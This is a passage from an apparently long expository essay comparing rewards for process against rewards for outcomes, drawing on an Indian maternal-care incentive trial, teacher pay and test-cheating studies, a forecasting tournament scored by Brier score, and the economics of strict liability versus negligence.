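and nothing if the clinic's rate was above the threshold. A clinic where 25% of mothers had a haemorrhage would earn 850 × (35 − 25), or 8,500 rupees (Rs). The guidelines contract worked the same way in reverse, paying for each point above a threshold. The terms below come from the contracts that Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, reprinted. The control group's averages for guideline steps come from Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Improving maternal and child health in India*.

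| What the contract paid for | Where payment began | Rupees per point | Control group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines contract** | | | |
| Pregnancy care | Above 85% | 3,700 | 78% |
| Childbirth care | Above 65% | 750 | 71% |
| Mother's care after birth | Above 50% | 450 | 41% |
| Newborn care | Above 80% | 1,850 | 58% |
| Newborn's later care | Above 70% | 950 | 52% |
| **Results contract** | | | |
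| Haemorrhage | Below 35% | 850 | 36.5% |
| Pre-eclampsia | Below 20% | 1,750 | 17.9% |
| Sepsis | Below 8% | 8,650 | 6.5% |
| Newborn deaths | No deaths | 15,000 in total | 1.2% |

Either contract could pay roughly Rs 150,000 (about $2,700), a little over 15% of a specialist's yearly salary. The researchers paid the bonuses at the end of the study, about a year after most doctors had signed.

Interviewers questioned 2,895 mothers between 7 and 20 days after they gave birth, aiming for 25 from each clinic. The researchers used these interviews instead of the doctors' own records because doctors tend to underestimate blood loss, and these doctors would have had a reason to. Nurses had earlier watched 150 deliveries, which let the researchers pick questions that mothers answered accurately. The doctors did not know which questions would count. A clinic that turned away risky patients or left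 births off its list would lose its bonus, and the researchers surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to check.

### Less bleeding under both contracts

Haemorrhage was 8.4 percentage points less common under the guidelines contract than in the control group, and 7.4 points less common under the results contract. These are relative reductions of 23% and 20%, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. With so few clinics, the trial could have missed a real difference of several points. Neither contract significantly changed the other three outcomes. Doctors can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99% of the control group already wore gloves during deliveries, a key precaution against sepsis.

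More than a third of the mothers in the control group counted as having had a haemorrhage. Studies that measure blood loss usually find a rate closer to one in ten births, so the mothers' answers probably included many cases of milder bleeding. A fall of a fifth on this measure is still an improvement, but it doesn't necessarily mean a fifth fewer deaths.

Doctors under both contracts seem to have made similar changes. They were about 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to stock injectable drugs that make the womb contract to reduce bleeding. Surprisingly, the guidelines contract did not measurably increase guideline-following in any of the five areas it paid for. Most of the recommended steps have little to do with bleeding, so one or two useful changes might not show up in the averages. The trial is therefore better evidence that the bonuses worked than of how they worked.

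The results contract also led doctors to give mothers less advice about caring for the baby at home. About 35% of doctors had said beforehand that newborn deaths were the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and they generally blamed what families did at home. Doctors paid for results apparently put their effort where they expected it to earn them more, as the multitask model predicts. The guidelines contract paid for the advice itself, and doctors under that contract gave as much of it as before.

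The researchers found no sign that doctors turned away risky patients, as New York's heart surgeons seem to have done. Both groups with bonuses treated women who were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to have complications, judging by their backgrounds. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that better care attracted these women. If so, the bonuses may have done more good than the main figures show.

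### Who bore the risk

The results contract paid doctors Rs 56,812 on average (about $1,033), and the guidelines contract paid Rs 13,850 (about $252). *The Costs of Asymmetric Information in Performance Contracts* (Mohanan, Miller and colleagues, 2016) attributes the gap to the extra pay doctors need for bearing risk.

The results contract exposed doctors to luck. When 25 mothers were interviewed, a clinic earned Rs 69,200 for the sepsis outcome if there were no cases, Rs 34,600 if there was one, and nothing if there were two. A clinic that changed nothing had a 19% chance of the full amount, a 32% chance of half and a 49% chance of nothing, if its patients faced the control group's average risk.

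But risk is probably not the main reason for the gap. The doctors did not bargain over these payments, and neither contract could cost them money. The researchers set the payment rates in advance to fit a budget, without knowing how hard each target would be to meet. As the table shows, the results contract started paying at pre-eclampsia and sepsis rates that the average control clinic already beat. The guidelines contract required better care than the control group's average in four of the five areas.

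A clinic with 25 interviewed mothers and the control group's average risks would have earned about Rs 45,000 on average under the results contract without improving at all, because lucky clinics collected a bonus and unlucky ones paid no penalty. Under the guidelines contract, a clinic with exactly the control group's average scores would have earned only Rs 4,500. These figures are rough because real clinics differ, but they suggest that most of the extra money was paid because of lenient thresholds and good luck. The doctors could not be sure of their bonuses, and the funder paid for luck that it could not distinguish from good care. Mohanan and colleagues warn against generalising from the fourfold gap, because a less generous results contract might have worked just as well.

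### Who knew what to do

A doctor can earn a bonus for following guidelines without understanding why they work, but to earn one for results she has to know which changes will reduce bleeding among her own patients. Highly trained doctors should therefore do better than others under the results contract, but not under the guidelines contract.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Under the results contract, doctors with advanced training in obstetrics had haemorrhage rates about 9 percentage points lower than less qualified doctors, and the contract made them more likely to report trying new strategies. Under the guidelines contract, the two groups did not differ significantly. But the 9-point gap was only weakly significant. When the researchers adjusted for the better equipment in the specialists' clinics, the gap stayed about the same size but was no longer even weakly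 significant. The 2019 paper presented the difference as a finding, while the journal version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), says only that highly qualified doctors "may have performed better". *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, puts the gap at 11 points.

J-PAL also reports that the results contract reduced haemorrhage by 13 points among less conscientious doctors and had no effect among more conscientious ones. Perhaps the more conscientious doctors were already doing what they could.

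### Conflicting accounts of the trial

According to some earlier accounts of the trial, paying for results failed. *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care*, a June conference abstract by Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016), reported that the guidelines contract reduced haemorrhage by 28% and the results contract did not improve health. Their August report for 3ie, a charity that funds evaluations, gave the same result. A working paper by an overlapping team, also from August, found that haemorrhage fell by about 20% under both contracts, and later versions agree. 3ie's *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India* still gave the older result in November 2020.

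The tables in the 3ie report adjust for differences between districts, while later versions also adjust for differences between interviewers. The added adjustment could explain the change in results, since some interviewers may record heavy bleeding more readily than others. The researchers had planned it before interviewing any mothers, which is a good reason to prefer the later result. Still, the effect of the results contract, which moved from nothing to 7.4 points, is less certain than that of the guidelines contract, which hardly moved.

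### Paying pupils to read or to score well

The economist Roland Fryer tested paying American pupils for effort and for results in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011). In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read, after passing a short computer quiz on it. In New York, fourth graders could earn up to $25, and seventh graders up to $50, on each of ten tests during the year.

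The New York payments had no detectable effect on achievement. The Dallas payments had none overall, but English-speaking pupils there did significantly better in reading. That was the only significant gain in the study, which also included payments for grades in Chicago. A gain in one subgroup could be due to chance. Fryer also notes that the trials were too small to rule out effects that would justify the cost.

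His interviews in New York suggest why paying for scores might fail. When he asked pupils how they could earn more, they talked about reading the questions more carefully. None mentioned studying harder or asking a teacher for help. They wanted the money but did not know how to raise their scores. Less qualified doctors in Karnataka may have had the same difficulty. Paying pupils to read books may avoid this problem, because a seven-year-old knows how to read another book.

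Paying for particular steps can still draw effort away from others. In Houston, Fryer and Richard Holden paid fifth graders and their parents when the children mastered specified maths objectives. The pupils gained about 0.08 standard deviations in maths and lost about as much in reading. The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of 0.2 would lift an average pupil past about another 8% of the class.

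### Photographs of teachers

A more basic problem in some schools is that the teacher is often absent. *Incentives Work* (2012), by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan, describes a study of 113 small village schools, each with one teacher, run by a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan. About half the schools were given cameras with tamper-proof clocks, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children.

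Teachers in the other schools earned a flat Rs 1,000 a month. Teachers with cameras earned Rs 500 plus Rs 50 for every day they attended beyond the tenth, so a teacher who came on 20 days earned the same Rs 1,000 and one who came on 25 earned Rs 1,250. Teacher absence fell to 21% in the schools with cameras, compared with 42% in the others. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

Paying for attendance worked because these teachers were willing to teach once they had come to school. A teacher could have posed for two photographs and not taught in between, but surprise visits showed that teachers with cameras taught about as much as the others when they were present.

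*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes a similar scheme for nurses in Rajasthan that failed. Nurses had to stamp a time clock, and the government promised to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance rose sharply at first. The clocks recorded absences accurately enough, but local health officials did not want to punish the nurses and began excusing more and more absences. Within about a year and a half, the scheme had no effect.

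### Bonuses for test scores

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses for results in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Their *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) compares 200 schools where teachers could earn bonuses with 100 where they could not. Teachers earned Rs 500 for each percentage point gained in their pupils' average score after the first five. The bonus depended on the scores of a teacher's own pupils in half of the 200 schools and on the whole school's scores in the other half.

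After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They did better on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding, and also in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Learning to read and calculate probably helps with other subjects, and Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for this exception to the multitask problem.

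Muralidharan later followed the schools for five years. Pupils who had spent all of primary school under individual bonuses were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.35 ahead in language. The school-wide bonuses had a much smaller effect by then.

*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a narrower effect in Kenya. Teachers in 50 schools could win prizes worth up to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well in the district exams. Pupils' scores rose on those exams but not on a separate test without prizes, and the gains faded after the programme ended. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not attend more often or set more homework.

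New York City spent about $75 million between 2007 and 2010 on bonuses for schools that met their targets. Each of these schools received $3,000 per teacher, and most shared the money almost equally. In *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement* (2013), Fryer found no improvement in pupils' achievement, and possibly some harm in larger schools. In a school with sixty teachers, one teacher could do little to change the school's result and would be paid much the same whatever she did. The targets also combined test scores, progress and surveys in a formula, which made it hard to see what would earn the bonus.

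*Teacher Merit Pay* (Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Matthew Springer, 2021) combined 37 studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.043 standard deviations, much closer to New York's result than to Andhra Pradesh's.

### Altered answer sheets

Outsiders ran the tests in the Indian trials, but ordinary schools often let teachers supervise the exams used to judge those teachers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes that had both a jump in scores one year followed by a fall the next and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

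Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year, and more often when the stakes were higher. In 2002 the city let them test their detection method by retesting about 120 classes under closer supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a year's worth of progress. Classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answer patterns kept most of those gains, so the method could distinguish good teaching from cheating.

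Atlanta's school district set test-score targets for every school, paid bonuses for meeting them, and threatened to dismiss principals who missed them. State officials noticed classes in which an improbable number of wrong answers had been erased and replaced with right ones. In 2011 investigators reported cheating at 44 schools and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the educators of racketeering. The cheating also harmed pupils, since a false pass could hide a child's need for help.

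### Features of the schemes that worked

Payments worked most clearly when the people receiving them could do noticeably more and knew how. Village teachers in Rajasthan were missing two days in five, so they could improve by coming to work more often. New York's pupils, by contrast, did not know how to raise their scores. Sometimes people also need money for materials. In a trial of 350 Tanzanian schools, Isaac Mbiti and colleagues (2019) found that grants alone did not raise scores and bonuses alone had at most a modest effect, but the two together worked well.

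Who controls the evidence also matters. The researchers in Karnataka questioned patients, and the cameras in Rajasthan had clocks that teachers could not alter. In Atlanta, however, teachers could change the answer sheets, and the nurses' supervisors could excuse absences. Paying for steps instead of results does not prevent this problem, since the nurses' scheme paid for attendance and still failed.

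Bonuses for results also need a measure that is hard to game. Kenya's teachers could raise exam scores by drilling pupils for the exam. In Andhra Pradesh, the tests included questions that pupils could not easily answer through drilling alone. The effects of individual bonuses lasted better there than those of school-wide ones, which fits the failure of school-wide bonuses in New York. But the three programs differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the cause of their different results.

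More elaborate bonus formulas have not clearly worked better. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (2023), Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper compared two kinds of bonus, again in Tanzania. One paid teachers according to how each pupil ranked against others who had started at a similar level, which in theory gives teachers the best incentive to help everyone. The other paid for each pupil who reached certain skill levels. Both raised scores for weak and strong pupils alike, and the simpler one was more cost-effective.

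Two recent trials tested ways of judging teachers on their conduct as well as their results. In Rwanda, Clare Leaver and colleagues (2021) scored teachers on attendance, lesson planning, observed teaching and pupils' learning, and paid a bonus to the top fifth. By the second year, extra effort by teachers under this scheme had raised learning by 0.16 standard deviations. In Pakistani private schools, Tahir Andrabi and Christina Brown compared pay rises based on test scores with pay rises based on the head teacher's judgment. Both raised test scores by similar amounts, but the score-based rises did some harm to pupils' social and emotional development. Unlike a distant ministry, the heads could see how their staff taught every day.

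## Forecasters scored on reasoning or on accuracy

Nobody can watch a forecaster think, so anyone who relies on forecasts has to judge the forecaster by a written explanation or wait to see whether the forecasts come true. Psychologists have compared these two approaches since the 1990s. Their laboratory experiments mostly favoured judging the reasoning, but a much larger test, a ten-month forecasting tournament, favoured judging accuracy.

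### The laboratory case for judging reasoning

In a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, people judged the attitudes of strangers. Some expected to justify how they reached their judgments, while others were accountable only for accuracy. Those who had to justify their process used more of the evidence. Patil and colleagues report that this group's probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. The judgments of those accountable for accuracy varied more for reasons unrelated to the truth.

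Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that demanding results gives people no guidance on how to achieve them, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. They also suspected that it causes stress. But Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, found only one experiment that had measured stress, and stress was about the same whether people were judged by process or by results.

Using more evidence does not always improve a judgment. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that people in a 1996 study who had to justify their procedure also used irrelevant information more often. An explanation that mentions every available fact may look thorough even when many of them are irrelevant.

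The benefit also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that judging people by their process improved their answers in simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer, but not in complex ones, where the clues interact. For example, if people must learn to judge how poisonous an insect is, each spot might add two units of poison and each centimetre of leg three in a simple task. In a complex task, spots might matter only on insects with long legs. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to explain oneself helps people work out how much each clue adds, but does not help them compare a new case with cases they remember, which is how people tend to handle complex tasks.

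Later experiments cast doubt on the advantage even in simple tasks. When Sluga repeated the simple task, the effects were about half as large and the evidence for them was much weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues had 144 people each make 250 judgments about pictures of insects, which was a complex task. One group had to explain 20 of their judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This didn't change their accuracy or how they approached the task, and a second experiment with a simple task gave the same result. However, everyone in the first experiment also earned money for accuracy, so it tested adding explanations to an outcome rule, not replacing one.

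Patil and colleagues also object more broadly to the laboratory studies. Experimenters usually told people that they would have to explain their process, but not what a good process was. People who don't know what an evaluator wants tend to think more even-handedly, because they need a position they can defend to anyone. Most organisations do publish their standards, and employees can then follow them without thinking. Participants judged by process also often expected an interview, which may have made them feel respected, whereas those judged by outcomes often received only a bonus.

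### A tournament with 137 questions

The tournament tested the two rules on harder problems and over a longer period. A research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored it, and the Good Judgment Project, a team based at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the experiment from August 2014 to June 2015. The 137 questions were about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities, which they could explain in writing and change until the question closed.

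The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to three groups. About a third of the volunteers worked alone and the rest in teams. Everyone took the same 90-minute course, which taught habits such as finding out how often similar events had happened before, updating forecasts as news arrived, and reviewing mistakes. The researchers told the outcome group that only accuracy counted, and the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process counted, so bad luck could not hurt their scores. The hybrid group was judged equally on both.

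### The Brier score

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that North Korea will test a missile, and so a 20% chance that it will not. If the test takes place, the score is

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

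If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. In the tournament, the score for each question was averaged over the days the question was open, so forecasters gained by being right early.

A forecaster who wants the best average score should report exactly what she believes. If she thinks the chance of a test is 80% and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% worsens it to 0.40.

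This protection against gaming weakens if the forecaster cares only about coming first. Suppose a contest has five unrelated questions, and everyone correctly believes that one answer to each is 70% likely. A contestant who says 100% every time will score worse on average than those who answer honestly. But she has a 17% chance of being right on all five and beating them all, which is a high chance of winning in a field of a hundred. Sluga notes that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates promised prizes to the five most accurate people in their outcome group, which may have encouraged this gamble and made outcome rules look worse than they are. The tournament also ranked people by accuracy, but the gamble would almost never work over more than a hundred questions.

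### Better forecasts or better explanations

The researchers compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts and scoring that average on 135 questions. They also showed the forecasters' written comments to outside readers, who were forecasting the same events, and recorded how often the comments led a reader to change a forecast.

| Group | Judged on | Brier score (lower is better) | How often a comment changed a reader's forecast |
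|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | Reasoning and effort | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives the right answer a 63% chance scores 0.28, and one who gives it a 59% chance scores 0.33. The difference is modest but too large to attribute to chance.

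Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. The researchers had expected the process group to do better at first, while the outcome group was still learning, and then to fall behind. Over the whole season, the difference between the two groups' individual forecasters was small, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the hybrid group did as well as those in the outcome group.

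The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its comments led readers to change their forecasts 106 times per 1,000 readings, compared with 82 for the outcome group. Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' comments. An organisation might accept slightly worse forecasts from an analyst whose explanations improve many colleagues' forecasts.

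### How the researchers scored reasoning

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four counts: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links each written explanation contained, how many news stories they clicked on, and how many comments they marked as especially useful. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the three previous seasons. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated the comments from one to five for usefulness and for how well they applied the course. About 11 people rated each comment, without seeing who wrote it or what probability it supported.

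The researchers told people roughly how the score worked but not which behaviours they were counting. Someone who knows that clicks earn points can click on news stories without reading them, and move a forecast from 40% to 41% and back to add two more forecasts to the count. Padding was still a problem. The researchers had to exclude comments that contained only text from a pull-down menu, and one forecaster had submitted about 60% of these.

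But secrecy also makes a score less useful as guidance, and guidance is supposed to be the main advantage of judging people by process. A forecaster with a low score could not tell whether to read more news or revise more often, much like the New York pupils who did not know how to raise their test scores. For the first three months, the process group did not even receive its peer ratings, only examples of good comments. The monthly letter that the researchers reproduce also tells these forecasters, apparently by mistake, that they will be judged on accuracy. If the letter went out in that form, some of them may have been confused about how they would be judged.

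### A bad rule or a bad measure

The process group's poor accuracy could mean that judging people by their reasoning is a mistake, or only that this score measured reasoning badly. The score may well be at fault. In earlier seasons, forecasters who revised frequently were more accurate, but they weren't rewarded for revising and may have done so because they were following the news closely. Rewarding revisions encourages less attentive people to revise too, without making them more attentive. Studies of the sepsis bundle had a similar problem, because simpler cases more often got compliant care. Developers who reward AI models for each step of their reasoning face the same risk.

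The peer ratings were only somewhat more informative. More accurate forecasters tended to write comments that readers rated more highly, with a correlation of about 0.27. The process group got higher ratings than the outcome group, largely because its members wrote longer comments and reported using more of the techniques from the course. Once the researchers controlled for both, the difference was no longer significant. The ratings were also new that season, so nobody had checked beforehand whether they predicted accuracy.

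The course may no longer have helped much by 2014–15. It had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but that season an untrained group judged on accuracy scored 0.27, about the same as the trained outcome group. If following the guidelines no longer made much difference, rewarding people for following them could not have made much difference either.

The researchers acknowledge that defenders of process rules can always blame a defeat on a badly designed rule, and that they had only one chance to design theirs. But they had three years of data on what accurate forecasters do, far more than most organisations have when they write their standards. A better way to score reasoning may exist, but an ordinary employer would probably produce a worse one. The hybrid group's results also suggest that the main mistake was to ignore accuracy altogether. Judging people partly on their reasoning reduced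 accuracy only slightly and made their explanations more persuasive.

### Conditions that favoured judging by results

The tournament was an unusually good setting for an outcome rule. About three times a month, forecasters learned how a question had turned out, and they had many chances to apply the lesson. There were also enough questions for luck to average out. The researchers' figures imply that distinguishing a gap of this size from chance would have taken about 40 questions, even when comparing the averages of groups of about 600 people. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu) reports growing evidence that forecasting skill is stable, so a long record of accuracy is evidence of a forecaster's skill.

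The forecasters also differed from typical employees. They had volunteered, 94% had a degree, and they could leave if they disliked the rules. About 20% of the process group dropped out, compared with 15% of the outcome group, so the people who stayed in the two groups may not have been quite comparable.

The tournament provides only weak evidence that either rule is better than none. People who were not judged scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a similar group judged on accuracy. But both groups had joined after seeing media coverage and used a separate website, and only the group judged on accuracy had been trained. The researchers describe the assignment to these two groups as random in one place and not random in another. Welton Chang, who worked on the tournament, found in several studies of very unpredictable or politically charged questions that holding people accountable generally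 did not improve their judgments and sometimes made them worse (*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, dissertation, 2017).

### Intelligence analysts

The agencies that paid for the tournament mostly judge their own analysts by process. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, quote a 2007 directive that sets eight standards for American intelligence analysts. Seven concern practices such as describing sources, stating uncertainty and arguing logically. The eighth is accuracy, with the caveat that it can be hard to establish.

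That warning is reasonable. If an analyst predicts an attack and the government prevents it, the forecast looks wrong. A forecast of what sanctions would do cannot be scored if the government never imposes them. Agencies could also game an accuracy score. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers might add easy questions to their analysts' workload, or excuse a failed forecast as "just off on timing". The tournament's organisers prevented this by writing the questions themselves, setting exact deadlines, and allowing for question difficulty when they compared individuals. Analysts competing on accuracy might also keep useful information from one another.

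Process standards can also fail if analysts put their effort into looking rigorous or if reviewers all share the same assumptions. Nor do they stop politicians from judging agencies by results, usually by the latest disaster. Critics blamed American agencies for missing signs of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that such blame changes how readily agencies raise the alarm without making them better at recognising threats. For example, an analyst who warns whenever the chance of an attack seems above 30% might fail to warn of an attack and then lower the threshold to 10%. The analyst would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

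They recommend that agencies score large numbers of forecasts and use the scores to test their training, hiring and incentives. An agency could then keep the reasoning standards that made forecasts more accurate or explanations more useful, and drop the rest.

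## Accident law: liability for carelessness or for any harm

Courts usually have to judge someone after a single accident, whereas a forecaster can be judged on her answers to a hundred questions. American courts usually hold people liable for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care (negligence), not just because they caused it (strict liability). Courts generally impose strict liability only for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). Blasting with explosives is a standard example.

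Strict liability is an outcome rule because it holds people liable for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. Negligence holds them liable only if they were careless, which makes it a process rule, but courts apply it only after harm. Under negligence, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages, and a careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes none either. The court has to reconstruct what the driver did, and knowing that someone was hurt can make careful driving look careless, an error called outcome bias.

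### One precaution under two rules

Suppose a demolition company takes a job that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage to the building next door. Bracing the walls costs $30,000 and cuts the chance to 5%. Bracing prevents $50,000 of damage on average, so it is worth its cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm.

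Both rules give the company a reason to brace. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $80,000 if it braces ($30,000 for the bracing plus 5% of $1 million) and $100,000 if it does not. Under negligence, it pays only the $30,000 if it braces, because no court will find it careless. If it does not brace, it again expects to pay $100,000.

The general version of the model adds up the costs of care and of accidents:

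x + p(x)h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the injurer pays the whole sum and so chooses the best level. Under negligence the injurer also chooses it if the court demands exactly that level, because an injurer who spent less would have to pay for accidents and would gain nothing by spending more.

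Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and what the injurer actually did. Some precautions leave no evidence. For example, a court can rarely find out how often a driver checked the mirror, so negligence gives drivers little reason to check it. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they have a reason to take even precautions that nobody else can see.

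### Careful people who do too much

The two rules can also lead the company to different decisions about whether to take the job at all. Suppose the job is worth $60,000 before the costs of bracing and accidents, and those costs total $80,000 even with bracing. The job then does more harm than good. Under strict liability the company would bear the full cost, so it turns the job down. Under negligence it pays for the bracing but owes nothing for the remaining risk, so it takes the job and the neighbours bear an expected loss of $50,000.

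In economics, a person's activity level is how much of an activity they do. The main example in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is driving. A careful driver who is not liable for accidents may go out on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Similarly, if careful taxi drivers do not pay for the accidents they cause, fares are too low and people take too many taxis. A court could in principle ask whether a journey was worth making, but it would have to know what the journey was worth to the driver.

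This argument applies to common activities as much as to rare ones. Driving, for example, is very common, and careful drivers still kill people. Shavell thinks the law is mistaken to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities.

Strict liability has the opposite weakness when victims can also prevent accidents. If drivers pay for all the harm, pedestrians have less financial reason to look before crossing. A court can restore that reason by refusing compensation to careless victims, a defence called contributory negligence. But careful pedestrians then still have no financial reason to walk less on dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm can get everyone's behaviour right, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss to drive or walk the right amount. The better rule depends on whose activity it is more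 important to limit. Pedestrians have good reasons to look before crossing under any rule, however, because money cannot make up for an injury such as a broken spine.

Liability also matters less when the victims are customers who know the risk. If diners could tell which restaurants were likely to make them sick, a dirty restaurant would lose business even without lawsuits. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant cannot charge more for keeping its kitchen clean, so competition gives it no reason to do so.

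### Injurers who cannot pay

The example so far assumes that the demolition company can pay for any damage it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the party that causes harm cannot pay for all of it. A judgment-proof company can lose no more than its assets. The table shows what companies of different sizes expect to pay in total, including the cost of any bracing.

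| Company's assets | Strict liability, no bracing | Strict liability, bracing | Negligence, no bracing | Negligence, bracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $400,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

The largest company braces under both rules, the middle one only under negligence, and the smallest under neither. Under strict liability, bracing halves the chance of having to pay, which saves a company 5% of its assets on average. That saving reaches $30,000 only if the company has at least $600,000. Under negligence, a company that braces is not liable at all, so bracing saves it 10% of its assets on average, which reaches $30,000 if the company has at least $300,000.

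Limited assets also remove strict liability's advantage in discouraging harmful activities. A company with $400,000 will take the $60,000 job under strict liability, because it expects to pay only $40,000 in damages, and it won't brace. It would also take the job under negligence, but it would brace, so negligence is better for companies of this size.

This calculation assumes that bracing does not reduce the money available to pay victims. If it does, a company facing bankruptcy is partly spending money that its victims would otherwise have received, which makes care cheaper for the company. In the example, this lowers the threshold under strict liability only slightly, to $570,000. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. Negligence therefore does not always have the advantage, though it is likely to where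 a single, clear precaution is enough to avoid liability.

### When nobody knows the standard

The model also assumes that the company knows how much care the court will require. In practice, the law may require only "reasonable" care, and the company learns what that means after the accident. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead people to take too little care or too much.

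Too little care is the more familiar problem. Suppose a company that did not brace has to pay damages only a quarter of the time, because neighbours fail to sue or cannot prove what happened. Its expected damages fall from $100,000 to $25,000, which is less than bracing costs.

Uncertainty can also lead to too much care, because extra care makes a court less likely to find fault. Suppose the company can brace more heavily for $45,000, which cuts the chance of damage only from 5% to 4.5%. The extra $15,000 prevents just $5,000 of damage on average, so it is wasteful. But if a court would find ordinary bracing inadequate half the time and heavy bracing inadequate only 5% of the time, the company expects to pay about $55,000 with ordinary bracing and $47,000 with heavy bracing, so it will choose heavy bracing, mainly to protect itself in court.

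Calfee and Craswell found that a court's errors need not cancel out, even if they are equally likely in both directions. The traditional advice is to multiply damages by four if only one careless injurer in four has to pay, to make up for those who escape. This works in the first example, but in the second, courts would do better to halve the damages. The company would then expect to pay about $42,500 with ordinary bracing, $46,000 with heavy bracing and $50,000 with none, so it would choose the ordinary bracing. But a court would need to know a great deal about its own errors to make this correction.

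### Rules before the accident

A government can also require precautions before anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability is more attractive when companies understand their own risks and precautions better than officials do. An official who knows little about demolition may require useless bracing or fail to require bracing that is needed. Regulation is more attractive when injurers are too poor to pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue. People who breathe an odourless carcinogen may not find out for decades, and even then may be unable to identify the polluter.

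Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors must visit everyone. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants spend a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Motor accidents produce about half of American accident litigation, and he suspects that much of it is waste, since drivers already have reason to be careful for their own safety and to avoid criminal penalties.

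The first consideration can change if liability discourages companies from learning about their risks. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that AI developers may avoid investigating dangers that a plaintiff could later accuse them of knowing about.

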